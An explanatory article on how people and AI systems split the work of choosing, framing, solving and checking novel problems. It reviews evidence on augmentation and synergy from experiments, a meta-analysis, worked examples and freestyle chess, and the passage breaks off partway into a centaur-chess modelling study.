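# How people and AI systems divide work on novel problems

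## The steps in solving a new problem and how the division of work is measured

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now share much intellectual work, in very different ways. Sometimes a person asks a chatbot for a suggestion and then decides alone. Sometimes an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, does nearly everything while someone checks on it occasionally. Researchers in computer science, economics, medicine and philosophy compare these arrangements to find out which work well. The comparison is hardest when the problem is new, because there is no standard procedure to divide up and someone has to decide what the problem is before anyone can solve it.

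### What makes a problem new

A problem is novel when the solver, human or AI, has no known method to apply directly, so the same problem can be new to one solver and familiar to another. Suppose three siblings have to arrange help for their 84-year-old mother, who can no longer manage alone. They have never done anything like it, but a social worker does it every week, and a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) has been trained on enormous amounts of text, including many accounts of how families cope. The siblings, however, know that their mother won't open the door to a stranger before ten, and the model doesn't have that information. Some problems, such as an unproved mathematical conjecture, are new to everybody.

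Donald Schön spent years observing how architects, psychiatrists and other professionals work. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983), he points out that a physician who recognizes measles can match the case to known techniques for diagnosis, treatment and prognosis, but can't do this with a novel case that is "not in the books."

Novelty is different from vagueness. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) applies his distinction to science, where someone must formulate an ill-structured problem before anyone can try to solve it. A famous conjecture is well-structured because mathematicians know exactly what they are trying to prove, and it is still novel because they have no proof. The mother's care is an ill-structured problem even for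 the social worker.

### From choosing to supervising

Authors divide the process differently. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) divides research in information theory into formulating a problem, solving it, verifying the result and explaining it to human readers. A slightly finer division into choosing, framing, translating, solving, checking and supervising makes it easier to see who does what.

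Choosing means deciding which problem deserves the effort. The siblings could start with their mother's finances, her loneliness or the state of her roof, and they start with daily care. AI systems can already do some choosing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people set a research area in one or two sentences, and an AI agent wrote its own candidate questions and picked one. All five runs ended in a finished paper. But over 13 development runs, changes to those opening sentences coincided with large shifts in the questions' topics, so a person may still have a large influence by writing very little. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) assessed the quality of questions by testing methods on past astronomy literature and checking whether later research took up the questions they produced. Prompting a language model alone did not work reliably,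 and a search program with no language model beat it on one measure. The study tested only one prompting strategy with one family of models, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do in general.

Framing means deciding what the problem is: the goal, what would count as a solution, and what the solver may ignore. Schön insisted that problems "do not present themselves to the practitioner as givens" and that practitioners construct them from puzzling and uncertain situations. When professionals consider what road to build, geography, money and politics come mixed together, and they can apply engineering to how to build the road only after they have settled on one. If the finished road then destroys a neighborhood, they face uncertainty again. He also held that there is no problem to solve while people's ends conflict. If one sibling wants their mother safe, another wants her in her own home,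 and she mainly wants not to be a nuisance, no timetable for her care is correct until they have settled that conflict. Schön thought framing lay outside technical method, but that doesn't by itself show that an AI system couldn't do it.

Good work can fail if the problem is framed badly. Fischer, in *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, gives the example of cockpit doors. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, regulators and airlines framed the problem as keeping intruders out, and they required reinforced doors that lock from the inside. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door, which worked as intended, to lock the captain out, and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Fischer thinks a language model might have drawn attention to pilots' mental health in 2002, though he concedes that hindsight makes such stories easy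 to tell. He also cites an experiment by Shin and colleagues, published in 2025, that found no evidence that language models help designers reframe problems, although experienced designers did get more novel frames from the models. Inexperienced designers did not benefit.

Translating means restating the new situation as a familiar kind of problem, so that known methods apply. Once the siblings agree that their mother will stay at home with someone there for meals and at night, they have a shift rota to fill, much like a hospital ward's. A translation always leaves something out, and this one treats the siblings as interchangeable, though they are not interchangeable to their mother. Schön warned of professionals who force a situation into a mold that suits their techniques.

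Solving is then the comparatively simple task of filling the rota, and checking means finding out whether the rota works. Supervision is needed when an AI agent does part of the job. If the agent messages the siblings, books paid carers and pays the invoices, someone has to watch it, correct it, approve the larger steps and stop it when it books the agency their mother dislikes. Unlike checking, which is done on a finished answer, supervision happens while the agent is still working. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, describe agents as changing the person's role from operator to supervisor.

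People rarely go through the steps once, in order. In *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, an interview with John Bennett, Schön says designers keep forming new understandings of a problem as they make new moves. The siblings, for example, may learn that nights were never the difficulty only after their first rota fails.

### Why a checkable answer is easier to hand over

An answer is checkable if a test, a computer program or a known result can show whether it is right. The siblings can spot a gap in the rota on Thursday night in a minute, so they can let an AI system fill the rota without knowing how the system works or trusting it much. Even a solver that fails nine times in ten is useful if its failures are easy to spot. But it may take months to find out whether their mother is content with the arrangement, and a mistake there is hard to undo.

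Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this difference. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing improves, with the cost of verifying the result, which is constrained by the human time it takes. They argue that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early because users could judge the output in seconds. They see danger in work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because firms have an incentive to use the output anyway. A second AI system can miss the same errors as the first, which limits its value as a checker.

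Mathematics is partly exempt from the limit of human time because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. But Tian and Narayanan note that Lean establishes only the formal statement it was given, relative to its definitions and assumptions, so someone must still confirm that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. They judge a result by its weakest indispensable link. Similarly, the cockpit door could pass every test of its strength and lock, but those tests assumed the frame was sound.

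### Three reasons a step stays with a person

The simplest reason for a person to do a step is that AI does it worse. For example, a visiting daughter can notice that her mother has stopped eating, but a language model with no access to the kitchen can't. Such reasons tend not to last. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Susskind recalls that his colleagues once made a firm distinction between routine tasks, which they thought machines could do, and non-routine tasks, which they thought machines could not, and that this distinction turned out to be wrong.

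People may also want to keep a step, however good the alternative is. One of the siblings cooks on Sundays because she wants to, although a paid carer cooks better. Susskind observes that people often value how something came about and who did it, as well as the result. Scientists have another reason to keep some steps. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* warns that if they hand over all their problem solving, they may lose the expertise they need to find problems.

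Finally, law or responsibility may require a person. Someone with legal authority has to sign for the mother's medical treatment, and an AI system would not gain that authority by making better medical decisions. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) notes that human accountability can still matter even where AI is more accurate. It also points to what the researcher Elish named the "moral crumple zone", in which people bear responsibility without enough control over the system. Keeping a person formally in charge does not help if that person cannot see or stop what the agent is doing.

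In practice the reasons overlap. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports interviews with legal experts about what they would not delegate. Many would keep the final writing of legal documents even if AI could produce strong drafts. Some cited ethics and risk, one feared losing a personal voice, and another pointed to European Union rules that require human control. A few were open to delegating any task as long as a person oversaw the work. Knowing only that lawyers write their own final drafts, an observer could not tell which reasons applied or whether a better model would change what they delegate.

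Statistics can also blur the reasons people keep some work. Dominski and colleagues had language models rate 99,157 small pieces of work from American occupations. The models estimated what AI could do, once for the technology alone and once allowing for economic, regulatory and organizational constraints, which separates what AI is able to do from what it is permitted to do. But another question asked whether a person keeps the advantage because of physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment, and a "yes" doesn't show whether the limit is ability or permission. Cost can also keep work with people. Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people but go unused because a cleaner is cheaper.

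### Augmentation and synergy

To find out whether working together pays, researchers give the same task to people alone, to an AI system alone and to people working with the system. Call the three scores H for the human, A for the AI and T for the team, with higher scores better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, define two outcomes:

Augmentation: T > H

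Synergy: T > max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the larger of the two scores

Many papers call synergy "complementarity". It is the harder test, because the team has to beat its stronger member.

A study can show synergy only if it measures the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. If it leaves out the AI alone and finds that the team does better than the person, the two may have corrected each other's mistakes, or the AI may simply have been better and the participants did well by copying it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes this point and asks why, in the second case, a person should take part at all unless ethics or law demands it. If a study leaves out the person alone, a team that beats the AI may still do worse than the person would have done alone.

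Most experiments lack the third arm, in which the AI works alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an updated survey of the field, covers 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, of which only 171 included a score for the AI alone. On average, the survey found augmentation but no synergy. The synergy finding rests on that small subset, which may differ from the rest.

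Augmentation is sometimes the right thing to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues say that where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, the practical question is whether the person does better with help. A is still worth knowing in these cases because, if it is higher than T, the difference is the performance lost by keeping a person in the process.

Both measures fit novel problems imperfectly. The 2024 review left out tasks that a person or an AI system cannot do alone but can do with the other, and some new problems may be of this kind. Also, an experimenter who gives everyone the same task and holds an answer key has already chosen and framed the problem, so H, A and T measure only what happens afterwards.

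"Better than the stronger member" can mean two things. Suppose that, of ten cases, the person gets the first six right and the AI gets the last seven right. A team that always picks the right answer scores ten. This beats both members, so it counts as synergy by the usual definition. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, studies a stricter benchmark that takes the better of the two answers on each case. That benchmark also scores ten, so the team only ties it. Ferrario proves that a team that merely chooses between the two answers can never beat this benchmark, since the answer it picks is at best the better one. To beat it, the team has to produce an answer neither member offered, as when estimates of 90 and 110 average to a true value of 100. The stricter benchmark is an ideal, because nobody knows beforehand whose answer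 to trust on each case. The usual definition compares the team with options an organization could choose in practice, which are using the person alone or the AI alone.

### The case against synergy as the only standard

Some philosophers think the field relies too heavily on synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that researchers can compute it only once they know the right answers. A dermatologist examining a new patient's mole doesn't have the right answer, and synergy measured in the past may not persist after a software update. Synergy is also purely relative, so a poor system and an untrained user achieve it if they do slightly better together than either does alone. An average can hide worse results for some groups of patients. A tiny gain that took hours of extra review counts the same as a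 large one that took no extra work. Finally, no team can outscore an AI system that makes no errors, so synergy with such a system is impossible, even though a person who defers to it is following a reliable procedure.

They propose to keep synergy as one piece of evidence among several. Under their framework, computational reliabilism, someone is justified in accepting an output if the process that produced it is reliable. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis could consider the team's record, including any synergy, along with whether the method meets medical standards and whether the clinic trains its staff, monitors errors and assigns responsibility. They also supply a reporting checklist and a formula that accounts for the cost of collaboration. The formula multiplies that cost by λ (lambda), the improvement the institution demands per unit of cost, and subtracts the result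 from the team's improvement over its stronger member. If the remainder is positive, they call the synergy efficient. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree, and each extra round of comparison delays court cases for very little gain in accuracy, so the laboratory does not pursue it.

The objections are strong against using synergy as a reason to accept the next answer, or as a target for regulators, which the three philosophers explicitly advise against. Synergy can still describe what happened in an experiment. The philosophers' replacement has its own drawbacks. Each institution sets its own λ, so two hospitals could read the same results and disagree about whether the teamwork was worthwhile. The philosophers ask only that each institution report and defend the value it chose. A record of reliability also requires a run of similar cases,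 which don't exist for a problem that is new to everyone.

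## The 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Despite these objections, the largest body of experiments on human-AI teamwork can be used to test for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled these experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They searched three research databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed citations to and from the papers they accepted. They kept an experiment only if it reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to compute how much the scores varied. Of the 5,126 papers the search produced, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments. Many tested several conditions or scored the work in several ways, so the experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing a team's score with its members' scores.

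The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If people alone average 70 points, teams average 75 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

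On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but did worse than the better of their two members by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). So there was augmentation but no synergy, which Malone called "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The teams also beat their weaker member by 1.14, which means a typical team finished between its two members and nearer the stronger one.

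The average hides a great deal of variation, and chance differences between samples of participants explain only about 2% of it. Among the decision experiments that measured accuracy, 140 of 315 comparisons put the team ahead of both its members. Two features of the experiments help to predict which teams won:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against the better member (95% interval) | Team against the person alone |
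|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 |

In the deciding tasks, people picked from a set of options or gave a number. In the creating tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for creating includes zero, so these 34 results don't establish synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

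Results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Teams usually gained when the person was better and lost when the AI was. Researchers had studied two other features much more, whether the AI explained its answer and whether it stated its confidence, but neither made a detectable difference.

### Fake reviews, birds and satellite images

The meta-analysis illustrates this pattern with two tasks from one study. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online and had each label 30 items. The "AI" was a mock-up with preset error rates. It was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, 40% of five items of one troublesome kind and 20% of five of another, or 73% overall. The experimenters told participants that it was 90% accurate. One group also saw warnings on the ten troublesome items, and the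 team scores below come from that group.

People alone got 55% right when spotting fake hotel reviews, little better than chance, while the AI got 73% and the two together got 69%. When identifying birds, people alone got 81%, the same mock AI got 73%, and the two together got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

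The details partly support them. Participants who worked without the AI could tell red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. Those who saw the AI's answers without a warning did significantly worse on these birds because they accepted its wrong answers, which is called over-reliance. Those who saw the warning went back to judging the birds themselves.

On the reviews, the warnings helped in an unexpected way, by reducing under-reliance (rejecting AI output that is right). People did no better on the reviews that carried a warning, but they followed the AI more often on the ordinary ones, where it was nearly always right.

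The participants could have done much better still by reversing the AI's answers on the ten troublesome reviews, where it was right only 20% of the time. Each review was either real or fake, so the reversed answers would have been right 80% of the time. A participant who did this and accepted the AI's answers on the 20 ordinary reviews would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, even without being able to judge any of the reviews. The information participants needed for synergy was on the screen, but Cabrera and colleagues think they didn't know how to use it.

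The study's third task, classifying satellite images, fits the pattern less well. People alone got about 90% right, far better than the AI, but adding the AI made no significant difference, with or without warnings. A gain is more likely when people outperform the AI, but it isn't guaranteed.

### How a better AI can turn a gain into a loss

A made-up example shows the difference between how accurate the person and the AI each are and how well the person chooses between them. An insurance office has 100 claims, 60 routine and 40 unusual. The AI judges 95% of the routine claims correctly but only 40% of the unusual ones. The claims handler judges 80% of each kind correctly. On each claim, she either follows the AI or relies on her own judgment.

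| Who decides | Routine claims right (of 60) | Unusual claims right (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| Handler alone | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Team, always using the better source | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Team, using the better source three times in four | 54.75 | 28 | 82.75 |
| Improved AI alone | 57 | 34 | 91 |
| Team with the improved AI and old habits | 54.75 | 32.5 | 87.25 |

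If the handler always followed the AI on routine claims and her own judgment on unusual ones, the team would score 89. Real people are less consistent, so suppose she uses the better source three times in four. She then follows the AI on ten unusual claims, where it gets four right and she would have got eight. She also overrules it on 15 routine claims, where she gets 12 right and it would have got 14.25. Her over-reliance loses the team four correct answers, and her under-reliance loses it 2.25. The team still scores 82.75, more than either member would score alone.

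If the handler uses the better source with probability p, the team scores 64 + 25p. This beats her own score of 80 only if p is above 0.64. If she chose by tossing a coin, the team would score 76.5, and she would do better to ignore the AI.

Suppose a new version of the AI gets 85% of the unusual claims right and scores 91 alone. The handler still overrules it on three-quarters of the unusual claims, though she is now slightly worse than the AI at judging them. The team's score rises to 87.25, so she gains 7.25 claims from working with the AI, up from 2.75. But the team now scores 3.75 claims below the AI alone. The meta-analysis likewise found that augmentation was larger and synergy was negative where the AI was the stronger member.

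The handler has not become worse at anything. Even if she noticed the improvement and again used the better source three times in four, the team would score only 88.25. It could match the AI only if she followed the AI every time. Teams would therefore lose to a superior AI even if people judged as well as before, though people may well be poor judges of when to trust such an AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

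An office that compared only the handler's results with and without the AI would count the new version as a success and not notice the missing 3.75 claims. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organizations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

### When synergy is impossible

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides a task into kinds of cases and assumes that the team's error rate on each kind lies somewhere between the person's and the AI's. It proves that, under this assumption, synergy is impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. The team can at best equal its better member on each kind, so if one member is always at least as good, the team can at best equal that member overall. In the insurance office, synergy becomes impossible once the AI reaches 80% on unusual claims. The AI alone then scores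 89% overall, which is also the most the team could score.

Synergy is also impossible if the person gives the AI the same weight on every kind of case. A handler who follows the AI on half of all claims, regardless of kind, gets exactly the average of her own score and the AI's. She can benefit from the differences between her and the AI only if she follows it more often on some kinds of claims than on others.

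The size of those differences also matters. Donahue and colleagues imagine doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 with an average error of 0.75 grades, and an algorithm with an average error of 0.5. In one version, the doctors give the algorithm more weight where it is stronger, and the combined average error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's alone. In another, the average errors and the weights are the same, but the doctors' and the algorithm's strengths differ more, and the combined error falls to 0.45, better than either alone. If the doctors instead trust the wrong source on each kind of patient, the combined error can rise to 0.79, worse than either alone.

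Donahue and colleagues also show, in a result relevant to new problems, that a team with synergy cannot improve on the person's own results for every kind of case. If it did, the AI would have to be better than the person on every kind, which would make synergy impossible. In the original insurance example, the team gains 6.75 routine claims over the handler alone and loses four unusual ones, so its total rises while it gets worse at the claims that most need a person. Donahue and colleagues worry about this mainly where the kinds of cases correspond to race, gender or other characteristics of the people affected.

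One assumption behind these proofs is that a team never does better on a kind of case than its better member. That holds for a handler who picks one of two verdicts, but not for partners who reach an answer neither would have found alone, which is what many people hope for when they take a new problem to an AI system. Another assumption is that all cases of one kind are alike. But the improved AI still gets six unusual claims wrong, and the handler may know better on some of them, perhaps because she has spoken to the customer. If she can tell which ones, those claims form a separate kind on which she is the stronger member, and synergy becomes possible again.

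### The inventory experiment

In one classroom experiment, people and AI together beat an AI that was stronger than the people alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a game in which they managed the stock of a single product, deciding in each period how many units to order. They earned a margin on every unit sold, paid to store whatever was left over, and lost any sale they could not fill. Demand could shift without notice, deliveries could come later than expected, and some orders never came.

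Two automated tools were available. One was a standard formula from operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions, which recommends an order from past demand and the expected delivery time. The other was a large language model that saw the formula's recommendation, along with dates and a description of the product, and could override it. Every participant played three rounds, using real sales data, and worked under a different arrangement in each:

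| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula advises, person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula advises, language model decides | 0.482 |
| Language model decides, person gives guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Language model advises and shows its reasoning, person decides | 0.534 |

In the best arrangement, the person read the model's recommendation and its reasoning before placing each order. Teams working this way scored 11% more than the model alone, even though people with only the formula had scored slightly less than the model. This result goes against the main pattern in the meta-analysis, where teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger member.

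Baek and colleagues attribute the gain to the kinds of mistakes the model made. It was good at detecting shifts in demand and accounted for, for example, seasonal swimwear sales, but it sometimes missed that an order had been lost, and people stepped in when that happened. People handled lost orders better than the model did, and because the model wrote out its reasoning, they could see when it was still including goods that would never arrive. An order is also a quantity, so a person could settle on a number that neither the person nor the model would have chosen alone.

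Baek and colleagues showed that at least some people working with the AI beat both their own solo score and the AI's. The minimum share who did so was between 30% and 60%, depending on the round. They could not observe the same person playing the same round both with and without the model, so they proved that the distributions of scores in the two groups set this minimum. The result matters because an average gain could also arise if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, in which case nobody would beat both scores.

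The experiment had no group of people working without a tool, so the comparison is with people who had the formula. The advantage may also not last. If the next model can detect lost orders, the person loses the advantage that made the team better, as the claims handler did.

When the model made each decision and the person gave guidance every four periods, the score was no better than the model's own and possibly a little worse. This is the closest of the arrangements tested to supervising an AI agent. The same people, with much the same tools, added a lot when they made each decision themselves.

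The timing of the guidance may be part of the problem. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the AI runs the whole task but asks the person when it needs a preference, private knowledge or permission. They tested it with 32 people who planned trips or outlined stories. It produced better results than an ordinary arrangement in which the person leads and calls on the AI, and it reduced the workload on tasks that favor AI. They did not test the AI alone.

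### Later evidence from generative AI

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average result for teams of people and AI, compared with the better of the two working alone, rose from −0.56 in studies from 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. The researchers called these potential signs of progress and recommended more work on using generative AI, which produces text and images, for creative tasks.

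Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 update on generative AI, which shares almost no studies with their earlier review, does not continue the trend. They found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). In 54 experiments, however, the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without eight unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. Using newer AI has evidently not been enough to produce synergy, at least in the ways researchers have usually combined it with people.

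AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, including searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It also checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors. This suggests that copying errors are rare, but the researchers admit that different models can make the same mistakes.

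The most useful clue in the update is that augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers had suspected this in 2024 but had found only three experiments that divided the work this way in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features of a patient's movements that an AI system was using, and the system then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI system sorted the images on which it predicted it would do better than a person and passed the rest to people. The combination got 84% right, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI. But when people edited summaries that an AI system had drafted, the summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 when people wrote them without AI.

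These results fit the insurance example, because under a fixed division the person no longer chooses between sources case by case. But the evidence is only a correlation, and experimenters who divide a task carefully may also have chosen a task that suits division.

People can also become better at choosing. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compared two language models of very different strength, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. Working with Llama raised people's scores by 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised them by 24. The gap between the two models working alone was much larger. The study attributes the gains to people's skill at drawing out useful answers, checking them for errors and relying on them to the right degree. Both models are now old, but such a skill would explain why switching to a better model raises a team's score by less than the difference between the models'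 own scores.

### What the experiments leave out

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis ended before today's AI agents existed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received input from the AI and then made the final decision. Such experiments measure how well people use advice on one case at a time. Someone who supervises an agent has to decide when to check its work, and may find that it has already taken many steps based on a false assumption. In 65 of the 370 comparisons, the AI was a mock-up, as in the bird experiment. The experiments also provide little evidence about how work goes outside the laboratory, which later medical trials and field experiments with professionals examine.

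Average scores can also hide rare, serious errors. An anonymous reviewer, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear such errors. The reviewer added that in software, an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a system. The published paper accepts that people may be worth including for this reason even where the AI is more accurate on average. But the pooled scores don't show whether people actually catch these rare errors.

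Few of the experiments posed problems like the novel ones people bring to AI systems. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from tasks with open-ended answers. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes the roles more fully. It reviews a different set of experiments, 54 studies published up to April 2025 that explicitly describe a human-AI "team". In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI system assisted one person, who made the final decision. In 17 of these, the task had a correct answer fixed in advance.

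In the review as a whole, people worked on ill-defined problems in 29 of the 54 studies and AI systems in 23, usually alongside well-defined ones. But Hughes and Habli count any problem without a predetermined solution as ill-defined, including planning and strategy, and most of the studies took place in games and simulations. In one, a person and several AI players fought enemy ships for control of planets. In others, teams searched a simulated disaster area for survivors. The players in these studies were given a goal and had to work out their own strategy.

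## Chess teams of people and computers from 1998 to today

People have competed in chess alongside computers since the 1990s, while the computers went from about the level of the world champion to far beyond it. This longer record makes it possible to follow teams as the computers improve, which most experiments don't allow because they test people with only one version of an AI system.

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In June 1998, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called advanced chess. Each player had a PC running a chess engine, a program that analyzes positions and suggests moves. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the match in León ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov wrote that the engines protected both players from blunders, which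 left them free to think about strategy but cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match can't show synergy, because it had only six games and no computer played alone.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 2005 the software company ChessBase hosted a "freestyle" tournament on its Playchess server. Entrants could use any help they liked, from computers or from each other. (The name now usually means a different game with shuffled starting positions, in which Magnus Carlsen won the 2026 world title, according to ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026).)

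Computers playing alone did badly. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, had two entries, and both were eliminated early, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). One unaided machine got further, but ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that a grandmaster working with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it.

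Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the Freestyle Chess Tournament as team ZackS, using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398 and reports that some grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about three points in a thousand games. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong colleague helping him, by 2.5 to 1.5.

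Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players who worked with their machines less effectively. His conclusion is plausible, but the final had only one win and three draws, and he inferred the quality of the process largely from the result. Nobody published a comparable account of how the losing teams worked.

### What the two amateurs did

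Cramton and Stephen described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or from the engines' suggestions, and each explored different ones. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared evaluations from different engines, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of positions, so they had some idea when to discount its evaluation.

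Human players also directed the engine's search. An engine of that time looked a limited number of moves ahead and missed anything further ahead, a weakness known as the horizon effect. A player could get around it by playing out a promising line and restarting the search from there.

Stephen's team did much of its work before the games. For the game they won in the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the server, and an order of moves that they hoped would lead Dobrov into the line they knew best, which it did. By move 16 they had about 62 minutes left, two more than at the start because each move added 15 seconds to the clock, while Dobrov had about 54. They later used the extra time to test plans. At move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because they thought another would drive Dobrov's queen to a worse square. The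 engines' move might also have won.

The method had limits. The team ran short of time in very complex positions. In an earlier round they nearly lost one game, and in the next they argued over a promising position and lost their advantage.

Cramton and Stephen were worse than the engines at judging most positions, so they would probably have gained little by choosing between the engines' moves and their own. Instead, they mostly prepared, compared several engines with each other and decided where to use computing time, none of which the engines did themselves.

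### Freestyle results after 2005

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that teams of a person and a computer, known as centaurs, consistently won the eight freestyle tournaments held in this series between 2005 and 2008. This may slightly overstate the centaurs' record, because the listed winner of the second tournament was Hydra's own team, and it is unclear how much its operators intervened. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own won the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, ahead of more than a hundred other entrants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

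Freestyle teams evidently had only a small advantage over good engines, even in the years when the teams were winning. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when the comparison measured how serious the mistakes were.

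Later winners looked more like technical specialists. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, 30 entrants played each other over two months, and in each round they could either choose the moves themselves or let an engine play unaided. Nickel (2014) reports in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* that the English player Anson Williams and his team, which included a specialist in opening databases, won by a single point. The runner-up, Alvin Alcala, played alone with three engines on rented servers, some with 16 or 24 processor cores, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*. In 2017, in a $20,000 event called the Ultimate Challenge, an engine came first and the best human-computer team finished third.

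The record is thin after that. The results were always hard to interpret because teams brought their own engines and hardware, so a win could reflect a better computer as much as a better person. Academic research hasn't filled the gap. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorted 84 lines of chess research published since 2023 and found only seven that examined whether people and AI complement each other, none of which studied a language model.

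Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared how the same people performed in ordinary and freestyle chess tournaments. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein's summary, they found no correspondence between the two. Krakowski and colleagues speculated that technical skills, such as analyzing data and configuring engines, mattered in freestyle tournaments rather than chess skill.

### Why a stronger partner is harder to help

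Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to reproduce the centaurs' success with two neural networks. Maia, which learned from human games and imitates a strong amateur, represents the human. Leela, which learned only by playing against itself, represents the computer. When the networks recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one of the two. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

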